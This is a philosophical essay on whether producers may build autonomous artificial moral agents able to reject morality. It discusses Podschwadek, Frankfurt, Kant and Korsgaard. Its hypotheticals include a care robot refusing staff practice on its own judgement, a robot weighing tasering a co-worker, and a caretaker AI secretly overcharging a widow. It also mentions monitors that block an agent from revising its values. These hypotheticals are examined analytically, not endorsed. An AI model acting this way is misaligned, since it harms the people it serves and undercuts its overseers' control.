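# Is It Permissible to Create Autonomous Artificial Agents That May Reject Morality?

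## What is being asked, and about what kind of agent?

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a robot or piece of software that can make decisions on moral grounds. Machine ethics studies how engineers might build such agents and whether they should. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser wrote that the field's ultimate objective should be "to build a morally praiseworthy agent".

The philosopher Frodo Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, took that goal literally. People praise someone for acting well when that person could have acted otherwise and did the right thing for moral reasons. To earn this kind of praise, a machine would need moral autonomy, the capacity to accept, revise or reject moral rules through its own reasoning. Podschwadek argued that anything that can accept moral rules for itself can also reject them. He therefore asked whether producers, if they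 could make fully autonomous agents, would be permitted to do so when some of those agents could become morally flawed, or even moral sceptics.

He sketched two answers. Society might accept the risk if such agents prove on average about as morally reliable as people and their benefits outweigh the harm from the few that go wrong. Or governments might require a safeguard that prevents an agent from revising its moral reasons, leaving it autonomous in everything except morality. He chose neither, and he stayed agnostic about whether anyone will ever build such an agent.

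### Four levels of ethical agent

In this literature, "agent" can refer to things as different as a wristwatch and an adult human being. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives an influential classification of agents into four levels.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks that funds are available and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, judge what it should do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For an example, Moor had to use Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical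 agent makes the same kinds of judgement and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something, as a belief is about the weather). The standard example is a normal adult human.

Things can go morally wrong on the lower levels too. Moor mentions a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam, which he calls an implicit unethical agent. But the computer has not rejected morality, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the virus. Even Asimov's robots, which weigh and interpret their laws, have those laws built in, and Moor's definition of an explicit agent does not require it to be able to question whether its principles deserve to be followed. Moor thought engineers should aim for explicit agents, and he saw no reason why robots could not be built to resist temptation and self-interest better than people do. Podschwadek asks about a machine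 that might go wrong without any temptation, simply by thinking about its rules.

### What a full moral agent can do

Podschwadek defines a full moral agent as one that has beliefs about its surroundings and its own condition, and also forms beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call "higher-order" beliefs. Such an agent decides whether its beliefs and desires are good reasons for acting, and revises them if they are not. For example, someone who wants to skip a hospital visit might form the higher-order belief that not feeling like going is a poor reason to stay at home. Podschwadek holds that without this capacity there would be no ground for making moral demands on an agent or for holding it responsible. Most animals therefore fall outside the definition, because they have beliefs and desires but cannot evaluate them in this way. They are at best moral patients,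 beings that can be wronged.

Podschwadek counted self-driving cars as mere carriers of information. People call them autonomous in an engineer's sense, which *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) explains as following a complex algorithm in response to the environment without human input in real time. Such a car chooses its route and brakes for pedestrians, but it cannot reflect on its programming and decide, for good reasons, to drive by different principles.

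This standard is demanding, and one might object that many people routinely fail it. Podschwadek granted that most of us act out of habit, on rules we may never have examined. His definition requires that we could examine those rules and could change what we do if they seemed unjustified.

Podschwadek left open whether his agent is conscious, in the sense that there is "something it is like" to be it, and his argument does not depend on the answer. For his purposes, an artificial system has a belief if some state inside it plays the role that beliefs play in human thinking. Moor's full agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will, which Podschwadek in effect separates. His agent needs intentional states in the functional sense and the ability to reflect on them, and he explicitly allowed that its reasoning might be part of a determined chain of events. It therefore falls somewhere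 between Moor's explicit agent and his full agent.

Philosophers dispute whether that spot exists. On what Formosa and colleagues call the standard view, which they take from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, moral deliberation itself requires consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against this by examining whether each capacity that moral agency needs (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) could exist without felt experience. Pain is the hard case because an agent that has never felt it lacks part of the concept. Such an agent could still know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of its reasons. Semler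 replies that people often follow a moral argument through without feeling any such pull, and nobody calls them unresponsive to reasons.

Podschwadek's question arises whether or not Himma and Véliz are right. If they are, an unconscious machine that rejected its moral rules would not be to blame for what it did next. But it would be no less dangerous, and its builders would still have had to decide whether it was permissible to create it.

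### Four ways for a care robot to go wrong

The phrase "morally flawed agents or even moral sceptics" conflates several different failures. A care robot in a nursing home might bring a resident her heart tablet every evening.

One evening a sensor misreads the dispenser, so the robot concludes that she has not had her tablet and gives her a second one. This is a factual error. The robot's moral commitments may be faultless, and better sensors would fix the problem.

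Now suppose that the robot reads the dispenser correctly and judges that it ought to bring the tablet at once, but finishes cleaning the corridor first. The robot has weak moral motivation. It accepts that her health gives it a reason to act but, much as people do, gives that reason too little weight against the cleaning schedule. Podschwadek thought that an agent reflecting on its rules might drift slightly towards letting non-moral considerations win more often. The amoralist is the extreme case, an agent that understands moral judgements perfectly well but is not moved by them at all.

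On another evening the resident, who is of sound mind, refuses the tablet. The staff's practice is to crush it into her yoghurt. After considering this, the robot decides that deceiving a competent adult about her own treatment is wrong, and refuses to do it. This is reasoned disagreement with human morality, or at least with the morality of this nursing home. The robot may be mistaken, though many nurses would agree with it. Either way, its objection is a moral one, and it counts as morally flawed only if it has misjudged.

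Finally, the robot notices that its rule against deceiving residents conflicts in this case with its rule about protecting their health, and that it has not learned which takes priority. After finding more conflicts and gaps, it concludes that none of these rules gives it any reason to do anything. The robot has then rejected moral reasons as such, and this is the only one of the four failures that makes it a moral sceptic.

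An observer would have trouble telling some of these robots apart. In the yoghurt case, the robot leaves the tablet uncrushed whether it objects to deception or has stopped caring what happens to the resident. A sceptical robot might even bring every tablet on time for years because doing so serves some other goal. The remedies also differ. Better information would correct the first robot but not the last, which already has its facts right. The robot that disagrees for good reasons may need no remedy, which is a problem for any producer who hopes to treat all departures from the rules as faults.

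### What "permissible" means here

Podschwadek took his terms from everyday morality, in which people call acts required, permissible or prohibited and hold one another to account on that basis. Building an agent is permissible, in this sense, if the producer violates no moral requirement by building it.

Whether creating such agents is morally permissible is a separate question from whether it is lawful. In a country with no statute on artificial moral agents, producers would be legally free to make them, but this would not settle the moral question. European Union guidance discussed in Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) likewise treats being lawful and being ethical as separate requirements for trustworthy AI, alongside technical robustness. Permissibility also differs from prudence, since a company might bankrupt itself on a robot that wrongs nobody or make a fortune from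 one it should never have sold. Finally, permissible does not mean required. If producers may build such agents, they may ordinarily also decline to. Allen, Varner and Zinser went beyond permission when they made the praiseworthy machine the objective of the whole enterprise.

Müller adds the useful test that a problem belongs to ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. The question of whether killing with AI is ever permissible, and under what circumstances, meets this test, while the mere fact that AI could be used to kill does not.

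Podschwadek's two answers only partly address his own question if "permissible" is understood in this sense. He described the small average risk as one that society might be willing to accept, and compared it with people's readiness to board aeroplanes. He introduced the safeguard as something governments would probably require if the risk were high, or if the public merely believed it was. These are predictions about what people will tolerate and what regulators will do. A society can be willing to run a risk that falls mostly on people who had no say, so each answer still needs a moral argument to show that creating these agents is permissible.

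### Are current AI systems moral agents?

Part of the disagreement about today's systems is over what "artificial moral agent" means. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), sorts the literature by how writers use the concept. "Separatist" writers apply the term to machines that behave as if they were moral agents, without claiming that they are. "Revisionist" writers change the definition so that machines can meet it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), for example, require only interactivity, adaptability and a basic kind of autonomy. "Accommodating" writers keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it. Semler takes this approach and concludes that a machine could in principle, but that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems do not. On Semler's account, these systems lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and they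 show only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires.

Other recent work reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model is fully described by a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, that the randomness in its sampling does not amount to choice, and that the model never owns its outputs as commitments. A functionalist will reply that a brain, too, can be described at a low enough level without mentioning commitments. Keshet considers and rejects functionalism, so the underlying disagreement is about what a mind is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency from moral competence and denies that current models have even moral competence, if that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

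Formosa and colleagues raise the objection most directly relevant to Podschwadek's definition. They compare current systems to people raised under oppressive conditions, because training imposes values on these systems from outside and the systems cannot critically revise them. They also claim that such systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, but this is less convincing now. Seth Lazar points out in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that AI agents already act in so many kinds of situation that no list of rules could cover them all.

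Lazar also thinks that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, an idea that would have seemed fanciful before about 2022. But Lazar distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and Lazar's group has so far worked mostly on the former. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* (2025), the philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents powered by language models and found that they meet three conditions of functional free will: goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions. The test draws on Daniel Dennett and Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List proposes that we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, instead of looking for a mysterious inner property.

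None of this shows that a current system is a full moral agent in Podschwadek's sense. A system could reason well about ethics and choose freely by List's standard, yet be unable to reconsider its own principles and act on the result. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside inner understanding and considers only whether a system's behaviour reliably approximates human moral action. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) includes the ability to revise principles among its conditions for saying that an AI has an ethics of its own, but deliberately leaves open whether this would amount to full moral agency. On Podschwadek's demanding definition, current systems are most likely not full moral agents. The strongest reason to think so is that they appear to lack the capacity for critical self-revision, which later systems could have.

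Podschwadek did not need this settled, because he asked whether producers would be allowed to make such agents if they could. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), likewise supposes that developers succeed in building non-conscious moral agents and asks which decisions people should still keep for themselves. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, uses "artificial moral agent" as a term of art for the machines that raise problems of control, and sets aside the question of which of them are really moral agents. There is also a practical reason to take the questions in this order, since permission to build something is only useful to a producer who has not built it yet.

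Lazar describes how developers might come to face this choice. They might find that they have already built a morally competent system and could add rational autonomy, roughly the ability to work out what one wants from life and to change one's mind about it. Lazar supposes that the two together are enough to make something a person, and asks whether it would be permissible to withhold the autonomy.

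## Why would full moral autonomy include the ability to reject morality?

Podschwadek's argument can be set out in four steps.

1. An agent earns moral praise for an action only if it acted on moral reasons that it endorses, which means accepting them as reasons in themselves and not as a way to avoid punishment or gain something else.
2. An agent can endorse moral reasons in this way only if it can reflect on them and judge whether they are good reasons for acting.
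3. An agent that can endorse moral reasons on reflection can also withhold its endorsement.
4. Therefore, an artificial agent that could earn moral praise could also reject morality.

Premise 1 matches how people ordinarily give credit. A cashier who hands back the right change only because a supervisor is watching has done the right thing, but nobody would praise the cashier's honesty. Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since following a rule without being able to think about it is not endorsing it. The dispute is over Premise 3.

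Podschwadek also gives a shorter argument for fallibility, which assumes that a praiseworthy person could have acted otherwise. But this supports only the weaker conclusion that praise requires the ability to act badly, which even a weak-willed believer in morality has. Someone who returns a lost wallet, for example, could have kept it out of greed while still believing that keeping it was wrong. To show that a praiseworthy agent could become a moral sceptic, Podschwadek needs the longer argument from endorsement.

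### Everyday rules and an agent's own reasons

An agent needs some set of moral rules to endorse or reject. Podschwadek does not choose among utilitarianism, Kantian duty ethics and virtue ethics, because their main premises conflict and philosophers disagree even about how to decide between them. He relies instead on everyday morality, which he calls "social morality". He admits that it is theoretically impure. It sometimes forbids an act whatever the consequences and sometimes weighs them. For example, parents who teach a child not to steal say that stealing is wrong, without mentioning its effect on the total happiness of society.

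How we interpret moral judgements matters to this argument. In a footnote, Podschwadek reads "it is wrong to do this" as roughly "according to a certain system of moral rules, it is wrong to do this". An agent can believe that and still ask whether the system deserves to be followed, just as an atheist can know what a church forbids without accepting its authority. Other philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong already sees a reason against it. On their view, an agent could not keep the judgement and see no reason to act on it. It could still become a sceptic, but only by ceasing to think that anything was wrong.

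Podschwadek describes the agent's reasoning using the idea of a "subjective motivational set" from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons*, which contains whatever can move a particular agent to act. Williams includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Podschwadek adds beliefs, and treats an agent's moral reasons as one part of the set. Followers of David Hume will object that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Podschwadek answers that desires alone are not enough either. A robot that wants to be in the next room will stay where it is unless it has beliefs about where the door is and how to open it.

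Williams used the idea to defend a much stronger claim, which Podschwadek does not adopt. In Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, Owen's family of soldiers insists that he has a reason to join the army, although he hates everything about military life. Williams doubted that this could be true if nothing in Owen's set would lead him, by sound deliberation, to enlist. On Williams's view, a robot whose set no longer held anything that could lead it back to morality would likewise be correct to deny that it had any reason to be moral. Podschwadek's argument requires only that deliberation can change what is in the set. As Williams noted, people drop a motive when they discover that it rested on a false belief, or when they imagine more vividly what acting on it would involve.

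### MU14 and the blocked doorway

Podschwadek imagines a service robot, Maintenance Unit 14 (MU14), that works in a military facility. It stows deliveries, repairs damage and keeps the place in order. Because this work is so varied, its makers gave it a capacity for autonomous reasoning. They also gave it a desire to act morally and some basic beliefs about what is required, permissible and prohibited.

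One day a crate blocks a doorway. MU14 wants to get through, checks whether it may move the crate, finds that it may, and moves it. On another occasion the obstacle is Frank, a human co-worker who is large enough to fill the doorway, slightly drunk and in a bad mood. Frank refuses to move. MU14 has a built-in taser, and three of its beliefs now matter:

- **Belief A:** tasering Frank would be an effective way to clear the doorway.
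- **Belief B:** tasering Frank in these circumstances is morally impermissible.
- **Belief C:** B is a valid judgement on A and should guide what MU14 does.

While MU14 holds all three beliefs, it rules out the taser. Under belief B, the option is forbidden, and belief C makes that decisive.

Now suppose that MU14 loses belief C. It still knows that the taser would work. It also still knows that the rules forbid using it, much as a tourist may know that local custom forbids wearing shoes indoors. But B is now only information about the rules, and no longer outweighs MU14's plan to reach the next room. MU14 may still choose not to fire, since it might need Frank's help with a delivery tomorrow or simply like him, but Frank's safety now depends on what else MU14 happens to want.

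Alternatively, MU14 might obey B only because it fears sanctions. Podschwadek places thoughts about sanctions on the same level as B because they are also evaluations of the option described in A. MU14 judges that using the taser would be a bad idea because someone might punish it or take it apart. Frank again comes to no harm, and a bystander would still see MU14 waiting in front of him. But MU14 earns no moral praise, and it will hold back only as long as it expects to be caught.

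In the three-level model, Podschwadek words belief C as the belief that it is "morally good" to accept B. This makes C a moral belief too, so an agent that doubted morality in general would have the same grounds for doubting C. A fourth belief in support of C would face the same problem. The argument works better if we read C as a belief about reasons, namely that B gives MU14 a reason to hold back, whatever else it wants. Podschwadek says something close to this later in the paper.

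MU14's makers gave it a desire to follow moral rules. Podschwadek stipulates that they left this desire open to change, because otherwise MU14 could not reason autonomously about morality. He imagines such agents developing somewhat as children do. They first follow rules because others demand it and later, if all goes well, accept the rules as reasons in themselves. Further reflection might undo this acceptance, as it did for the care robot that found conflicts and gaps in its rules, though such flaws might not justify giving the rules up.

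### Does endorsement require the ability to withhold it?

Podschwadek mostly states premise 3 without arguing for it, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose that MU14 examines belief B and that its design guarantees it will judge B valid whatever it finds. Its approval would then be worthless, like that of an auditor whose contract allows only clean reports, because it would not depend on what MU14 found. If MU14's approval does depend on what it finds, some possible findings would lead it to withhold approval.

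The argument so far covers only one rule at a time. MU14 could reject the rule about tasers and keep all its other rules, perhaps because it had found a moral objection to this one. Being able to question each rule does not obviously imply being able to question all of them at once, just as a crew that can replace any plank of its ship at sea cannot remove every plank together. Podschwadek answers that his agents form beliefs about the whole system: which rules it contains, how they interact and which should prevail in a conflict. An agent that can ask whether the whole system should guide its actions can presumably also reject that system.

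*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) is the best-known challenge to this line of thought. It argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. According to Frankfurt, this principle fails to distinguish the facts that make an act unavoidable from the facts that explain why someone did it.

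In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man called Jones decides to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is not responsible for the act, although he may be responsible for the earlier decision. MU14 would be in a similar position if it held belief C but left Frank alone only because it dreaded the scrapyard. In a second version, the threat would have been enough to move Jones, but he acts entirely on his original reasons, so his responsibility seems unaffected.

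One could reply that Jones was still free to defy the threat, so Frankfurt added a case designed to remove that freedom. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. He watches Jones and, if Jones is about to decide against it, will use hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to withhold any praise the act would normally earn, because Black's presence made no difference to why Jones acted.

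Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine could play Black's part. Suppose an engineer installs a monitor in MU14 that would restore belief C if MU14 were ever about to give it up. MU14 is never about to do so, and it thinks about Frank, judges that B gives it a good reason to hold back, and waits. If Jones deserves praise, so does MU14, even though it could not have ended up rejecting the rule. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) uses Frankfurt's reasoning to argue that machines could be morally responsible even if their mechanisms fully determined what they did.

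Podschwadek therefore goes too far when he claims that praise does not apply to an agent with no choice but to follow its moral programming. The claim is right when the programming produces the obedience. Under Frankfurt's own replacement principle, too, people are not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. But when its monitor stays idle, MU14 holds back for its own reasons, and it is hard to see why an unused device should deprive it of credit.

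Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out an influential objection about how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. He seems to need some earlier sign. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier causes have fixed it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise, and the example fails. Defenders have built cases that don't rely on such a sign, and the encyclopedia reports little consensus so far. Not all critics think determinism rules out responsibility. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the compatibility of the two and still dismisses Frankfurt's strategy as a bad argument.

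Podschwadek cannot make much use of the first half of that objection, because he allowed that his agent's reasoning might be determined. So when he says that a praiseworthy agent could have acted differently, he must mean it in a sense that can be true of an agent whose actions are determined.

### Praise, blame and a conscience installed at the factory

The principle that Frankfurt attacked is also weakest in cases of praise, which is where Podschwadek needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for the principle using the example of a bank robber. If she is to blame, she ought not to have robbed the bank, and if "ought" implies "can", she must have been able to refrain. There is no matching argument for praise, because someone who acts well has done what she ought to do. Wolf (1980) accepts this imbalance in *Asymmetrical freedom*, arguing that people who do the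 right thing for the right reasons are free and responsible even if they could not have done otherwise. On her view, only wrongdoers must have had an alternative to be responsible. Mayr reaches a more restricted version of the same conclusion from the roles that moral norms play in deliberation.

Martin Luther is the usual example of someone admired for doing what he could not help doing. When ordered to recant, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Defenders of the principle that moral responsibility requires alternatives reply that Luther's conscience was partly his own work, because he had alternatives in the earlier choices that shaped it. This is harder to say of a machine built with its conscience already in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on the Roman statesman Cato, whose admirers called him good because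 he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. By the same reasoning, any praise for MU14 should go to its engineers.

Benjamin Matheson's 2012 conference paper, *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility and Machines*, distinguishes strong from weak programming. A strongly programmed agent cannot escape its programming, which intervenes whenever the agent is about to think differently. A weakly programmed agent receives only a starting character and then takes an active part in its own development. It might turn out differently if it met someone who encouraged it to think in another way. Matheson argues that strong programming removes responsibility because it overrides the agent, which weak programming does not do. MU14's factory settings are weak programming. If Matheson is right, MU14 can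 itself earn praise, although an incompatibilist will say that the manufacturer's early choices still determined too much.

Some philosophers try to save the principle by weakening it, so that it requires only a general ability to do otherwise. Someone stranded in the wilderness, miles from the nearest car, can't drive at that moment but still has the general ability to drive. Likewise, Black's readiness to intervene doesn't change Jones's general abilities, and the engineer's monitor doesn't change MU14's. MU14 could still examine belief C, and would give it up if its findings were different and there were no monitor.

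If premise 3 is about this general capacity, it survives Frankfurt's examples. It also fits the comparison with the auditor, which showed only that some possible findings would change MU14's mind. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory of responsibility, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly requires that a responsible agent's way of deliberating be able to respond to different reasons. The agent need not be able to bring about the situation in which those reasons would be decisive.

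### Could an agent be free and never tempted?

Alejandro Rosas argues in *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines* (2012) that a machine could be free even if it were unable to act immorally. He was replying to Ryan Tonkens, who had argued that a machine built to follow Kant's ethics would find its own existence morally abhorrent, because its makers would have created a rational and moral being without freedom. Tonkens gave three reasons for thinking such machines would not be free: their programs determine what they do, people would create them to serve human ends, and nobody would want them to be free to act immorally.

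Rosas answers the first reason by arguing that morally relevant freedom is compatible with determinism and includes the ability to see one's own interests and defend them when others make the rules. His reply to the second is that people also choose their ends from a range they did not pick. A machine with the skills for several professions could choose among them, even if it based its choice entirely on where the need was greatest.

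For the third, he turns to Kant's idea of a holy will. Human beings experience morality as commands because part of them wants to do something else. A holy will has no such conflict and wills what is right of its own accord, so, as Kant wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, "ought is here out of place". Kant did not conclude that such a will lacks freedom, and Rosas sees no reason to conclude it about a machine. He also thinks it would be easier to build such a machine than to raise such a person. Evolution gave people selfish impulses, such as the temptation to cheat when others cooperate, alongside their moral emotions, but engineers need not build these impulses into a robot. Rosas expects the resulting machines to be morally superior to people and thinks they may come into conflict with them, which raises a dilemma about whether to block the machines' judgement.

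Kant's texts give this reading a good deal of support. In 1797 he denied that freedom of choice can be defined as the ability to choose for or against the moral law. Some scholars find the opposite view in his 1792 essay on evil, but Ware, in *Kant on Freedom*, argues that Kant held one position throughout. On this interpretation, freedom is a one-way power to follow the moral law, and human freedom differs from that of a holy will only in that it can be corrupted. People do act immorally and must answer for it, but they are not exercising an ability when they do, in roughly the way that someone who can add is not exercising that ability when they get a sum wrong.

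If Kant is right, premise 3 is false as it stands. If an agent withheld its endorsement from morality, its capacity to endorse would have broken down, and a perfect agent might have that capacity without being liable to such a breakdown. Kant's view is a more serious challenge to Podschwadek than Frankfurt's, because it would mean that an agent could be able to endorse morality without being able to reject it.

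This does not help a producer much, however. Rosas's machine is safe from temptation, but Podschwadek was already willing to suppose that artificial agents would be free of human bias and weakness of will. Removing selfish impulses would not stop an agent from reasoning its way out of its moral rules. Kant's holy will cannot do this because, on Ware's reading, the moral law is the law of a free will itself. Podschwadek's agent has only the mixed, untidy rules of everyday life, and nobody has shown that a flawless reasoner would endorse them. Engineers would in any case build imperfect reasoners, whose reasoning can fail. It would make no difference to Frank, lying on the floor, whether MU14 rejected morality by exercising an ability or because an ability failed.

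### A capacity to reject morality and a real chance of doing so

"Can reject morality" could mean two things. An agent has the general capacity to reject morality if its way of reflecting would lead it to give up its moral commitments in response to some possible considerations. There is a real chance of rejection if the agent might well give them up, given its motives and the circumstances it will actually meet. An agent can have the capacity with almost no chance of using it. For example, most people who were offered money to torture a stranger would understand the offer and have every general ability needed to accept it, but they would refuse, as anyone who knew them would expect.

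Podschwadek's argument supports the claim that a fully autonomous agent would have the capacity to reject morality, provided that one rejects Kant's one-way view or assumes that the agent reasons imperfectly. It does not show that there is a real chance the agent will do so. That chance depends on what the agent comes across and on its other motives, because, as Williams pointed out, deliberation has to start from motives the agent already has. A robot that found a gap in its rules might throw them all out if it cared about little besides consistency, but might try to repair the gap if it also cared about Frank.

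Podschwadek lists several harmless outcomes of this kind. An agent might improve its rules, improvise, or accept that morality sometimes gives no guidance. He concludes that a turn to amoral behaviour is possible but not necessary. Elsewhere he goes further and suggests that an agent with good cognitive capacities might quickly find reasons to change its stance towards the rules. This prediction about how such agents would reason needs its own evidence. A producer could accept all four steps of the argument and still not know how likely an agent is to reject morality.

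## Would reflection turn a capable reasoner into a moral sceptic?

Podschwadek argued that moral rules conflict with one another and leave many situations uncovered, citing the philosophers Annette Baier (1985) and Onora O'Neill (1987). He therefore thought it highly likely that an autonomous agent would sooner or later meet a case its rules do not settle. A machine with hard-wired rules would then fall back on some default, probably an ineffective one. An autonomous agent could look for a better solution, but it might also conclude that the rules are unfit to guide it and stop endorsing them.

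### A promise to a tenant

Suppose an artificial agent, the caretaker, manages a block of flats. A tenant tells the caretaker that he has lost his job, and it promises not to tell anyone. The next day his sister calls. She is about to guarantee a loan for him and asks whether he is still working. The caretaker's rules require it to keep its promises, tell the truth, and warn people of a serious loss when it easily can. Saying yes would be a lie, and saying no would break the promise. If it declines to answer, she may guess the truth, or she may sign the guarantee. The rules are inconsistent, and they are also incomplete because none of them states how large her loss would have to be to justify breaking the promise.

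The rules can give the caretaker reasons to act without settling what to do. The case is hard because the sister's possible loss counts in favour of telling her and the promise counts against it. As Williams noted in *Internal and external reasons*, an agent can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to do it.

An argument for scepticism therefore needs a further premise, such as that a set of rules gives reasons only if it is complete and consistent. Few things people rely on would pass this test. A doctor's guidelines for kidney disease and heart failure may recommend opposite treatments for a patient with both, but she does not conclude that medicine gives her no reasons. The caretaker's own goals would also fail, since it wants both to save fuel and to stop the pipes freezing. If such conflicts were enough to make it give up morality, it should give up running the building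 too.

The caretaker could make a better case by treating the rules' inconsistency as evidence. It might argue that the rules would fit together if they recorded moral truths, whereas centuries of custom and compromise would be likely to produce a patchwork. This argument has some force, but the rules could also be inconsistent because people have recorded real moral truths poorly, just as early maps of the same coastline often contradicted one another.

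The caretaker could respond in the harmless ways that Podschwadek allowed for. It could revise its rules so that it never again promises to keep a secret when someone else is about to risk her money on the matter. It could judge the case on its details, and perhaps ask the tenant to tell his sister before she signs. Or it could accept that some conflicts have no right answer, make a choice, and apologise to whoever loses by it. All of these responses leave moral reasons in place.

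Podschwadek described the danger in terms of beliefs and rational standards such as consistency, so that his argument would not depend on motives peculiar to humans. But an agent cannot use consistency to choose between repairing its moral rules and abandoning them, because having no moral commitments is as consistent as having commitments that fit together. The caretaker's choice depends partly on whether it wants to treat the tenant and his sister well.

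### An agent that cares about nobody

Another caretaker has no such wish. It understands moral language as well as any tenant, but it wants only for the building to run efficiently. A widow on the third floor never reads her bills. The caretaker could pay for a better heating system by adding a small false charge to them every month, and nobody would find out. Does it have any reason not to?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) uses the name "Central Problem" for the difficulty that this kind of agent raises. It comes from three claims, each of them plausible:

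- **Moral absolutism:** some acts are wrong for any agent, whatever that agent wants.
- **Moral rationalism:** if an act is wrong for an agent, the agent has a reason not to do it.
- **The Humean theory of reasons:** an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire the agent has.

The caretaker has no desire that honesty would serve, so on the Humean theory it has no reason to be honest. Moral rationalism then implies that overcharging the widow is not wrong for it. But if overcharging her is wrong whatever the agent wants, these claims cannot all be true. Philosophers disagree about which to give up, and their answers lead to different expectations about how reflection would affect the caretaker.

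Williams, who held a broader version of the Humean theory, would have treated the caretaker like Owen Wingrave. Sound deliberation from its motives could not lead it to honesty, so on his view it has no reason to be honest. We could still call it selfish or cruel and say, correctly, that things would be better if it behaved differently. But Williams thought accusing such an agent of irrationality was "bluff". If he was right, reflection would not make the caretaker moral, and it could make a kind agent cruel only if the kindness rested on a mistake.

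Williams also warned that we can seldom be sure someone's motives contain no such route. When a man insists that he has no interest in his health, we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. This suspicion is reasonable because people have many motives they rarely notice, but it is less reasonable about a machine that has only one goal.

Philippa Foot gave up moral rationalism instead. On her view, the false charge can be wrong even though the caretaker has no reason to avoid it. The caretaker could then agree with all the moral criticism and carry on as before.

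Michael Smith rejects the Humean theory. He expects that if all agents had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up with the same desires, whatever they had wanted at the start. If so, enough reflection would lead even the caretaker to care about the widow. Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but denies that agents would converge, because what an agent wants at the end depends on what it wanted at the beginning. This doubt is stronger for machines than for people. Human beings start out with broadly similar needs and attachments, so even if all well-informed people came to want the same things, that would not show that an agent that had only ever wanted an efficient building would come to want them too.

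### Does agency itself commit an agent to morality?

Podschwadek refers his readers to Christine Korsgaard for a general account of normative endorsement, but she is much more optimistic about where reflection leads. Korsgaard argues that before acting on a desire, a reflective agent has to ask whether the desire is a reason, and that it needs some principle to answer this. The principle comes from the agent's practical identity, a way of seeing itself that it values, such as being a parent or an engineer. An agent could give up any one of these identities, but without some identity it would have no reasons. She concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value the reflective nature that makes reasons possible, and ultimately value it in others too.

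The caretaker might see itself as the steward of an efficient building. Korsgaard's argument implies that it must then value its own reflective nature, but the caretaker could still grant that the widow's nature gives her reasons while denying that her nature gives it any. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone does not rule this out, and argues instead that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private to one individual. The widow's protection depends on this step. If it succeeds, an agent that became a moral sceptic would have failed to think things through, and greater ability should make scepticism less likely.

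*Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006) attacked constitutivism, the strategy of deriving norms from what it is to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains the objection using Enoch's comparison with chess. Anyone who plays chess must aim at checkmate, and the correct move is the one most likely to achieve it. But if the building is about to collapse, the correctness of a rook move gives the player no reason to stay and make it. The aim of chess matters only to someone who has a reason to play. Similarly, the caretaker could concede that all agents must value one another and then ask why it should be an agent. It might be content to be a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but lacks the feature from which the norms follow.

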